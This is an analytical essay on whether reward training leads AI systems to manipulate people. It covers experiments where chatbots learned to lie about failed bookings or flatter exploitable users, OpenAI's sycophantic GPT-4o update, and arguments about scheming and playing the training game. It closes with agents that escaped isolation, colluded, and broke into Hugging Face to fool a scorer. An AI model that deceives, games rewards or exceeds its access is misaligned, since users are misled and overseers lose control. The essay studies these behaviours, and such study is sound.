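The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In the 2% condition, their scores were the same as before. Adding ordinary safety examples improved some chatbots' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

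Using another language model to veto harmful conversations worked better, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about its success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The panel in the earlier example also ruled out a crude strategy but not a subtler one.

Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful answers as being for the user's own good, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. They are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

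Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, did not make the harm significantly worse. Williams and colleagues suspect that their method was too unstable to show such an effect. They did not test their chatbots on real users, partly because deliberately exposing people to them might be unethical. How far their results apply to real chatbots depends on whether at least a few real users would reward harmful answers.

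On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

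OpenAI added the ratings to several existing sources of reward. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of the sycophantic version. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy, the automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. If ratings had taught the model to please people against their interests, asking more users whether they liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

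The episode shows that a major company can train and release a much more sycophantic model than it intended. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect.

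### Rewarding sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for winning over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, 20 people with different personalities who chose between two messages. The models then learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. In one version of the training, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

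A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the results for the version that included comments. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience preferred the trained and untrained models' messages equally often.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
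| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In El and Zou's most striking result, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is a large relative change, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased. All these increases occurred even though El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful.

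The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou see a trade-off between success and honesty in their results, but only some of their figures support this. In the version without comments, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose to 1.43% while its win rate was only 50.1%, so the extra false claims seem to have gained it almost nothing. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

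They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. False claims probably explain only part of this. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so even if all of those pitches would have lost without it, misrepresentation would account for only 2.6 of the 6.2 points above an even split. The rest may have come from livelier writing or from exaggeration too vague for the check to count, such as a reference to "high-quality materials".

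Training on winning pitches may therefore have taught the models to write more specifically and enthusiastically, and the false details they added may have been a side effect. The sales results don't necessarily show that the models chose falsehoods because they work. A customer who buys the case because the pitch says it is silicone is misled either way.

### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

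In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real use outside experiments. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

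These figures mostly describe risks. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and found some in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

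When the chatbot distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and less often by inventing false information. In some of the worst cases, it used words like "CONFIRMED" to support users' beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them, or that they were prophets or gods. Many users sought the chatbot's agreement and built on it as the conversation went on, so they were partly responsible for the distortion.

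In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. If this reflects what users generally prefer, a developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for weakening some users' judgement. The finding supports the assumption Williams and colleagues made about their simulated users, but doesn't show that anyone would reward answers as harmful as those their chatbot learned to give.

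Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model on prompts they had created. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to weaken the user's judgement. A reward that takes honesty into account may therefore still fail to discourage such answers reliably.

These findings provide little evidence about whether training caused Claude's behaviour, because Sharma and colleagues did not compare models trained with different rewards. The rated conversations showed more of these problems in late 2025 than a year earlier, but the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust chatbots more. Users who gave high ratings may also have deliberately chosen to leave a decision to someone else, which isn't always a mistake.

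### Whether honest work could also earn the reward

The best evidence that a reward itself produces misleading behaviour comes from comparisons that change the reward and little else. Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators much less when they were rewarded for correct work. In the therapy experiment, a single chatbot gave harmful answers to the users who rewarded such answers and good advice to the others. The studies of GPT-4o and Claude involve real users but have no comparison of this kind.

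The experiments that produced the most manipulation also gave the models few honest ways to earn reward. The booking tool failed, so an honest chatbot could only report bad news. The exploitable therapy users wanted encouragement and rated it above good advice. In the original question-answering experiment, the model usually could not have known the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave it the whole passage, answering correctly became a good way to earn reward, and its accuracy rose by 23 points.

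The other results still matter, because real systems also face broken tools, faulty products and questions they can't answer. But they are better evidence of what a system learns when honesty lowers its reward than of what it learns in general. El and Zou's sales task made it easier to succeed honestly, since many products have real advantages to describe, and misrepresentation in that task rose by at most about half a percentage point.

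The size of some effects is uncertain because the experiments used simulated people. A language model playing a gullible user may be easier to please than almost any real person, and real people may have weaknesses that the simulation lacks. All the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found was a response to simulated ratings. El and Zou's models also learned from a simulated audience, but their test with real buyers suggests that the improvement in sales was not just a quirk of the simulation.

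A more direct test of Karnofsky's claim would let a capable model earn real people's approval either by doing good work or by misleading them, and would vary only how well those people could check what it did. None of these studies did all of that. Most also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much less able to deceive people or to succeed honestly than the systems Karnofsky had in mind.

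## Why the resulting goals might be ones nobody chose

Suppose a shop's AI sales assistant learns not to mention how often a television fails. It might dwell on good points out of habit, with no aim. It might aim to sell as many televisions as possible. Or it might aim to have as many prime numbers as possible written down, and sell televisions because a profitable shop will keep it running and buy it more computers. All three systems could write the same sales pitch and earn the same reward, but only the third is manipulating customers for a goal unrelated to its job.

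Showing that rewards favour manipulation therefore does not establish Karnofsky's full claim, which is that trained systems will manipulate people for some arbitrary goal. He needs a further argument about aims:

1. Training for ambitious tasks produces systems with aims.
2. A capable system with almost any ambitious aim would behave well in training, because behaving well serves that aim.
3. The intended aim, which is to act on people's informed wishes, is complicated and loses reward wherever the judges make mistakes.
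4. Nothing else in training picks out the intended aim.

If all four premises are true, a system will probably end up with an aim its developers did not choose. Karnofsky expects such aims to correlate with what the developers rewarded, so "arbitrary" here doesn't mean that every aim is equally likely. One of his examples is a system that wants digital representations of human approval.

### Whether hard tasks require aims

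*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) defends the first premise for systems that could do research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers have to specify the result they want. The system will also meet obstacles nobody foresaw. It can't have memorised a response to each of them, and working out a response when an obstacle appears takes much less computation than memorising one in advance. To do that, the system must be able to recognise which actions would still lead to the result.

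Barnett and Gillen define an aim of this kind by the condition

$$\mathrm{MI}(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here a stands for the system's early actions, s for later states of the world, and g for whether the goal was achieved. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small number. The condition is that once an observer knows how things turned out, learning what the system did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. "Cure this patient" meets this condition, but "never lie to this patient" does not, because a lie breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. Barnett and Gillen call such rules constraints, and they expect powerful systems to combine constraints with aims.

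They doubt that simple constraints would hold, since a ban on false statements still permits misleading omissions. To withstand a creative search for loopholes, a ban on manipulation would probably have to mention outcomes, such as whether the person's beliefs became less accurate. If so, developers can't make a system refrain from manipulation just by adding a short list of prohibitions to whatever goal it has.

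Belrose and Pope take a different view of goals, called goal reductionism, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They think a trained system learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. Even an explicit objective inside the system may explain little of what it does. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the lowest-scoring one. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fooled the scoring program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to cancel all surgery.

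The example is a good warning against inferring a coherent aim from one component of a system. But a planner that fails in this way could not run the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Gillen make a claim about how very capable systems behave, and they expect the insides of such systems to be messy. Goal reductionism is more of a problem for the second premise, which requires a system to work out that good behaviour in training will serve its aim.

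### Playing the training game

Cotra says an AI is "playing the training game" when it makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its developers but knowingly disregards their intent whenever that conflicts with reward. She compares this to how people respond to incentives set by others, from researchers who hunt for publishable results to deep-cover spies. A spy may be the most diligent official in a ministry, so her colleagues can't learn much about her loyalties from the quality of her work.

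The collector of prime numbers is in a similar position. If developers might alter or replace a system that performs badly, performing well protects its aim. A system can reason this way only if it knows it is in training, cares about something beyond its current task, and expects good behaviour now to help later. A system that lacks any of these would have no reason to perform well for the sake of a later goal, although it might still learn rewarded behaviour by habit.

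Cotra argues that ordinary safety measures would change how a model games its training but wouldn't stop it from doing so. If Magma, the company in her scenario, hires more thoughtful judges, its model Alex gains from manipulating those judges. If Magma stages temptations to catch Alex misbehaving, Alex gains from estimating how likely a given temptation is to be staged.

She then considers what would happen if Alex developed a benevolent goal early in training, such as helping and empowering people. Pursuing that goal straightforwardly would lose reward whenever people misjudged the results, so training would push Alex away from the goal, or at least from acting on it openly. The goal could survive to the end of training only if Alex behaved exactly as though it were maximising reward, which would include lying to its judges when lying earned more reward. Many other goals would have led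 to the same behaviour, so Alex's good record would not be evidence that its goal was benevolent.

Cotra thinks some of these goals are more likely than others. A drive to help people would have raised reward early on, before Alex understood its situation, which makes benevolence more likely than a random goal like making paperclips. But so would drives to understand parts of the world, to finish tasks quickly, or to do strange low-level things that no person would recognise as a goal. She thinks the drive that grows into an ambitious aim would depend on the natural biases of neural networks and of the training method.

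This argument gives more reason to doubt that Alex will be honest than that it will be benevolent. An early drive to help people might settle into a stable aim, and Alex might later learn to deceive its judges to protect that aim. Alex would then be a benevolent manipulator, and Cotra's reasoning gives no special reason to rule that out. The timing of the aim's formation also matters, because prediction and imitation will already have given Alex some tendencies before the rewards begin.

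Some people have suggested to Cotra that Alex might have scruples about seizing power, since most people with ambitious goals don't pursue them by violence. She answers that Alex's copies would be under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share their values, and that people in that position wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. But a system that shared its developers' values would have much less reason to rebel, so her answer assumes what the argument about aims is supposed to show, that Alex's values differ from its developers'.

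### The evolution analogy

Karnofsky and Cotra compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but it produced people who want status, pleasure and companionship, and who invented birth control. Someone watching might have predicted a species that aimed at reproduction. So a process that selects for one thing can produce capable minds that aim at others.

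The comparison with natural selection is weak in several places. Karnofsky himself says developers have many tools that natural selection lacked. Selection changed genes, which influence a brain that then learns for decades, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters directly. Developers can also test how a system responds to a new temptation before releasing it, but there was no such test of how early humans would respond to contraceptives.

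The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their prediction of AI systems with alien preferences on this analogy instead of on evidence. The objection is fair if the analogy is meant to show how probable such preferences are. One case of selection producing aims that differ from what it selected for shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen under a different process.

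Belrose and Pope think the analogy encourages a mistaken picture of aims. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because in a frog's normal surroundings the dots are quite often flies, and snapping at either brings the same food. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that no precise fact about the frog's inner goal needs explaining, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they were likely to meet. They say training has the same task, which is fairly manageable.

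Their reply works as long as the situations stay familiar. If someone puts the frog in a room full of drifting black pellets, whether it snaps at dots or at flies matters a great deal. Developers want AI systems to do things nobody has done before, so these systems will often face unfamiliar situations.

### When two aims explain the same behaviour

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the fourth premise more precise. Let A and B be two aims that a system might have, and let D be the behaviour that training rewarded. Then

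$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side gives the odds of A against B after training. On the right, P(A)/P(B) gives the odds before anyone considers the rewarded behaviour, and the other ratio compares how well each aim predicts that behaviour.

Suppose A is helping users, B is collecting prime numbers, and D is a run of 1,000 helpful answers. If a capable system would give those answers with either aim, the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Odds of 20 to 1 stay at 20 to 1, whichever aim they favour, even after another million helpful answers.

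Now suppose the judges rewarded false answers to ten further questions. A system that wanted to help users might have given each false answer half the time, while the collector of prime numbers, which is playing the training game, would have given it every time. The last ratio falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and odds of 20 to 1 in favour of helping users become about 51 to 1 against. If the helpful system also played the training game, the odds would return to 20 to 1 in its favour, but it would then be deceiving its judges.

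Training does not literally compare a list of possible aims, but Belrose and Pope observe that reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model works like Bayesian updating, with reward as the evidence about which actions to take. Because the updating concerns actions, it can't separate two aims that lead to the same ones. Which aim the network ends up with depends on what it was already inclined to become, and people who agree about the rest of the argument can disagree about that.

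### Counting the possible aims

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses "schemers", systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His strict counting argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current training episode. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

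Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of this argument, which wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training examples instead of generalising. A network that generalises must give the right outputs for new examples, while one that memorises can give any outputs for them. There are therefore vastly more possible memorisers, and by the parody's logic training should produce one. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers learned to add pairs it had not seen. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to each pair. Among those that fit all 992 examples, the share that gets even half of the new problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

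Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Some networks like these are close to good ones, but ordinary training avoided them and reached a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer how likely training is to produce a type of outcome from how many possible outcomes of that type there are. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

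The parody defeats the strict argument, because training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which he admits is "not especially principled". On this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility that training produces one deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to expect otherwise.

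Belrose and Pope think the parody works equally well against the hazy version. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks the success of networks that generalise shows that training favours some solutions over others, but someone must still show that it disfavours schemers. If training favours simple functions, for instance, a schemer might benefit from having a very simple goal. A schemer also doesn't behave like a memoriser, since it pursues the same goal during and after training. Carlsmith still thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires outweighs the advantage of a simple goal.

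According to another reply to Belrose and Pope, developers can find a memoriser by giving it new problems, which it fails, and then train it further. A capable schemer would answer the new problems correctly as well, because doing so serves its goal. One commenter pointed to a contrasting result by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a policy to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The policy learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, because going right and seeking the coin then earned different rewards. A system that understood it was in training and wanted something else would have collected the coin wherever it was.

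This reply defends the counting argument only for systems that can already scheme, and it doesn't explain how such a system would acquire its goal. Belrose and Pope suspect that scheming would be hard for networks to learn. It seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning. It also requires a system to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little.

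The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If one draws a random line across a circle, the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle depends on how one chooses the line. The chance is 1/3 if one chooses the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random distance along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses a random midpoint. Similarly, the fraction of possible aims that are friendly may depend on whether one counts descriptions of goals or settings of a network's parameters.

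A critic in the discussion of that essay replied that friendly aims would be a tiny fraction of possible aims under almost any description, unless someone built in very specific information to favour them. The essay's author compared this to animals with legs. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution readily produces legs because they are useful. Counting possible aims doesn't measure how hard it is to build a selection process that favours friendly ones, which is what matters. Developers put a lot of specific information into training, including trillions of words that people wrote. The count is therefore a reason not to assume that an AI's aim will be friendly, but a poor basis for concluding that it is likely to be unfriendly.

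### Whether the starting point favours dangerous aims

A practical example illustrates the objection that Karnofsky tacitly assumes dangerous starting tendencies. Suppose a company trains a self-driving taxi to get high ratings from passengers. The taxi could get them in many bad ways, such as speeding or refusing to pick up difficult customers. If the number of bad ways determined the result, the company would get a terrible taxi long before it had a system capable of deceiving anyone. In practice, the company would probably make a safe car first and then adjust the car's behaviour, within limits, to please passengers.

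The LessWrong commenter who gave this example doubted that training would produce a system benign enough to avoid ordinary cheating but still willing to deceive. Developers also choose designs whose smaller versions behave well, so the starting tendencies of the larger versions are not a random sample.

This is a serious objection to the claim that bad aims are the default, but it gives no positive reason to expect good ones. Designs may look good in small models because those models can't yet plan far enough ahead for their aims to make a difference. A defender of Karnofsky's view also said that the burden of proof lies on the other side, because it would be surprising if training failed to find a strategy that earns more reward. Given the Bayesian sketch, though, neither side can place the burden of proof on the other. Both assume starting odds that depend on facts about networks that the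 argument does not supply.

### What reward selects

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this doesn't make a system aim for reward, any more than selection for offspring made people aim for offspring. The REINFORCE update fits his description, since it contains no term for an aim.

Turner's argument removes one source of dangerous aims, because a system that doesn't care about reward would have no reason to seize control of the computer that records it. But the argument doesn't show which other aims a system would have, and Cotra had already allowed for aims other than reward. She thinks Alex could have many motives that grew out of its training history in a complex and chaotic way, much as human desires grew out of evolution.

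*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these possibilities. It treats motivations as patterns inside a system that gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen them. Several quite different motivations can gain as much influence as possible in this way. The table applies the idea to the sales assistant.

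| Motivation | Why the assistant sells televisions | What it might do if its score no longer mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It aims for the reward itself | Lose interest in selling |
| Schemer | Good scores help it gain influence for a later aim | Pursue that aim openly |
| Bundle of habits | Each of its habits has raised its score in some situation | Carry on selling in much the same way |

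Any of the three could leave out the television's failure rate if this raised sales. An assistant that acted on customers' informed wishes would mention it, and would receive less reward than all three. So a flawed reward makes the intended motivation less likely but doesn't favour any particular replacement. Which replacement develops depends again on starting tendencies, and on details such as how much planning the task requires.

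The replacements also differ in how closely they match Karnofsky's prediction. The schemer fits it, because it manipulates people for an arbitrary goal. A reward-seeker would manipulate whoever affected its reward, and its aim would be fairly predictable, though its developers did not intend it. The bundle of habits might mislead thousands of customers without doing so to achieve any goal. If training usually produces bundles of habits, Karnofsky is right that it can teach manipulation but wrong that the manipulation serves a goal.

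### A case for expecting the wrong aims

Barnett and Gillen do not rely only on counting. They describe several specific ways in which training that judges behaviour could leave a system with the wrong aim:

- **A false belief does the work of a value.** Developers punish a puzzle-solving system for hacking the program that checks its answers. It might learn not to value hacking, or it might learn the false belief that hacking doesn't work. If it later corrects the belief, it may start hacking.
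- **A constraint sits outside the aim.** Developers train a system to make money legally. It might learn the aim of making money, plus a separate mechanism that rejects actions resembling theft. It could then treat the mechanism as an obstacle and hire someone else to steal.
- **The aim changes.** A system takes its aim from the description of each puzzle. In a longer task, it mistakes some other text for a description and adopts a new aim.
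- **A means becomes an end.** A system that runs a factory gains from having influence over employees, and comes to value power over people partly for its own sake.

The factory example is the most relevant to manipulation. Influence over employees would help the system do its job, so training could reward that influence even if every judge assessed the factory's performance correctly. Outside training, the system might find it much easier to gain power over people than to run a factory well. The pursuit of such power could then have a large effect on what the system did, even if it were only a small part of its aim.

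Barnett and Gillen stress that only one such failure is needed for a system to have the wrong aim. If five independent failures each had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 67%. But their definition of misalignment covers any difference from the goals and constraints the developers intended. A factory manager that slightly overvalued influence would count, and so would one that planned to take over the world. It is therefore much easier to show that some failure is likely than to show that a dangerous one is. They also describe how each failure could happen without estimating how often it would, and they think it plausible that a mistake in their argument could dramatically change their conclusions.

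Critics in the LessWrong discussion of the report mostly objected to a later step in its argument. They argued that a system with unusual goals would still have reasons to trade, compromise and obey the law, at least until it was far stronger than everyone else. A defender of the report replied that such systems might obey the law only until they could safely evade it. The critics' point also applies to manipulation. The honest collector of prime numbers, who translates in return for computing time, has an aim nobody chose and doesn't manipulate anyone. A system might prefer this arrangement if people could check its claims and would stop dealing with it after a lie. It would then be honest because honesty served its goals, and would have a reason to stop being honest when that changed.

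### Short-term and modest aims

The second premise applies only to aims that good behaviour in training would serve. If a system's aim concerns only its current conversation, being kept in service next month does nothing to further it. The system would behave well in training only if its aim already matched the task or the score, so training could rule out most other short-term aims by giving low rewards to the behaviour they produce. In the Bayesian sketch, the last ratio would no longer be 1, and good behaviour would be evidence about the system's aim.

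In Cotra's scenario, training adjusts Alex to maximise reward only up to the end of the current episode, which gives some reason to expect short-term aims. But this reward neither encourages nor directly penalises concern for later episodes, so a system that cared about the distant future would score just as well as long as it played the training game.

Modest aims also weaken the argument. A system that wants ten prime numbers written down has almost nothing to gain by deceiving its supervisors for years, and could probably get what it wants by asking honestly. But Karnofsky expects modest aims to become less likely as developers give systems more open-ended work, such as outdoing the technologies and companies that other AI systems create. Such work could also lengthen the training episodes. A system trained on three-year research projects, like the Manhattan Project, might need to care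 about results three years away, even if it cared about nothing beyond them.

An AI with only short-term goals can still manipulate people. A chatbot whose only goal is a high rating for the current conversation has a reason to flatter the user or hide a failed booking, and it could do this to millions of people. But it would have no reason to accept a bad rating today to win someone's trust for later, and its conversations would not be parts of a larger plan.

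## What behaviour can show about a system's aims

Suppose an AI bookkeeper runs a charity's accounts, and the treasurer rates its work every month. It might refrain from manipulating her, or it might aim for high ratings and mislead her whenever that helps. Her chances of telling which kind she has depend on what she knows and what she will find out later.

| Situation | Refraining system | Manipulating system | Visible difference |
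|---|---|---|---|
| **The judge is right.** The treasurer understands the accounts. | Reports them accurately | Reports them accurately | None |
| **The judge is wrong and will find out.** She thinks a grant has arrived, and the bank statement comes next week. | Tells her it has not arrived | Tells her it has not arrived, because a lie would cost it more later | None |
| **The judge is wrong and will not find out.** She thinks a failing project is a success, and nobody will check. | Tells her it is failing | Agrees with her | The manipulating system gets the better rating |
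| **The system no longer depends on the judge.** Nobody can rate, alter or replace it. | Still acts on people's informed wishes | Pursues its aim, and misleads people only where that still helps | Possibly very large, but too late to correct |

Delayed checks can expose manipulative systems with very short-term aims, but not those with longer-term aims. A bookkeeper that aimed only for a good rating today would falsely say that the grant had arrived, and the treasurer would catch the lie when the bank statement came next week. A manipulative bookkeeper whose aim also depended on next week would tell the truth, so the check would not expose it.

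Whoever marks an ordinary test needs the right answer, so these tests mostly cover situations in which the judge is right or will find out. To test what a system does about a mistake the judge won't discover, an experimenter has to know something the judge doesn't, and the system has to believe the judge will never learn it. For example, the charity's auditor could privately confirm that the project is failing, say nothing to the treasurer, and see what the bookkeeper tells the treasurer.

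Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, predicted that people would draw opposite conclusions from the same good behaviour. Suppose weaker models misbehave, researchers train the misbehaviour out, nothing similar recurs, and eventually they find no more misbehaviour. We would expect this whether safety training had worked or the models had become capable enough to anticipate the tests and conform to them. She saw the same disagreement over bad behaviour. People who fear an AI takeover cite it as a warning, while others are reassured that it has been mostly harmless and easy to correct.

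Punishing bad behaviour found in tests can make later results harder to interpret. Cotra expects that if the model in her scenario tried to seize power too early and its developers gave the attempt a large negative reward, they would detect much less bad behaviour afterwards. But the training might have taught the model to wait until nobody could impose the penalty.

Only models that can anticipate their tests could be behaving well for that reason, so good behaviour across many varied tests is still fairly strong evidence of how a weak chatbot will behave in similar situations. The evidence becomes weaker as models become more capable, which is when developers would most like to rely on it.

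### Tests that could separate the two

The test suggested earlier, which varies the judge's opinions and whether the judge's score counts, can distinguish several kinds of system. The table shows how four of them would answer a factual question.

| System | Judge holds a false belief, score counts | Judge holds a false belief, score doesn't count | Judge holds a true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and well informed | True | True | True |
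| Honest but mistaken | False | False | False |
| Flatters out of habit | False | False | True |
| Manipulates for the score | False | Has no reason to give the false answer | True |

An experimenter who checks only whether a system agrees with a mistaken judge cannot tell an honest mistake from flattery, or flattery from manipulation. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it comes closest to the bottom row, because its answers depended on whether the user would reward them.

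The results would be harder to interpret for a system with long-term aims. Such a system might suspect that a score counts even when told it doesn't, or expect its answers to reach its developers anyway, and so agree with every judge and look like a habitual flatterer. The experimenter also has to compare the answers' claims, not their wording, since a good teacher explains the same fact differently to people who start with different beliefs.

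Rare manipulation takes many trials to detect. If a system took 1% of its opportunities to mislead a judge, an experimenter would need to observe about 300 opportunities to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Three hundred ordinary conversations would not be enough, because in most of them the system would have nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

Another test is to ask the system, before someone acts on its advice, what it is trying to get them to do and what it has left out. A manipulative system can lie in its answer, so the experimenter needs a way to check it. Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends one of two televisions and says that it has the better picture. The experimenter moves the assistant's bonus from one television to the other and changes nothing else. If the recommendation changes too, the bonus was influencing it, and the assistant's explanation was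 incomplete at best. The explanation may not have been a lie, because a network doesn't necessarily have an accurate account of what produced its answer. But the customer is misled either way, and the developers have found an influence that they could not have found by reading the explanation.

Experimenters can also ask people whether they still approve of a system's advice after learning more. Suppose 90% of an investment adviser's clients are happy with its advice on the day they receive it. Three months later, the experimenters choose half of the clients at random and give them an independent account of what the adviser knew and did not mention. If 60% of these clients are still happy, compared with 85% of the others, the new information explains 25 points of the fall and time explains the other 5. The adviser must not help write the account, because it could choose facts that make it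 look good.

A large fall in approval would show that the adviser had served its clients less well than they thought, but not that it had manipulated them, because an honest but incompetent adviser could produce the same fall. A benevolent manipulator might also keep its clients' approval if they cared more about the result than about the deception. Later approval is therefore the better test of whether a system acts on people's informed wishes, and moving the bonus is the better test of whether it manipulates them.

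These tests can't reproduce the situation in which a system no longer depends on its judges. Cotra pointed out that developers can't safely train a model in situations where humanity really is vulnerable to a takeover. They could stage such a situation, but a capable model might realise it was staged. She found no obvious experiment that both sides of the debate would clearly accept as a test of whether a model would take over if it could. She therefore urged researchers to check whether they agree on which observations would be worrying, and to look for tests that bear on their disagreements.

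### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in two separate security tests acted against outsiders without being told to. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The agents' responses to obstacles are evidence about their aims, although nobody designed the tests to reveal those aims. The agents might have been pursuing an arbitrary goal, trying to complete their task regardless of the consequences, or confused about what was real or what they were required to do.

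One group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra also wrote about the training game in 2022.

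The agents had to complete hacking exercises, but OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible ones. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the exercises. But they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't actually running that check.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

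| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing.

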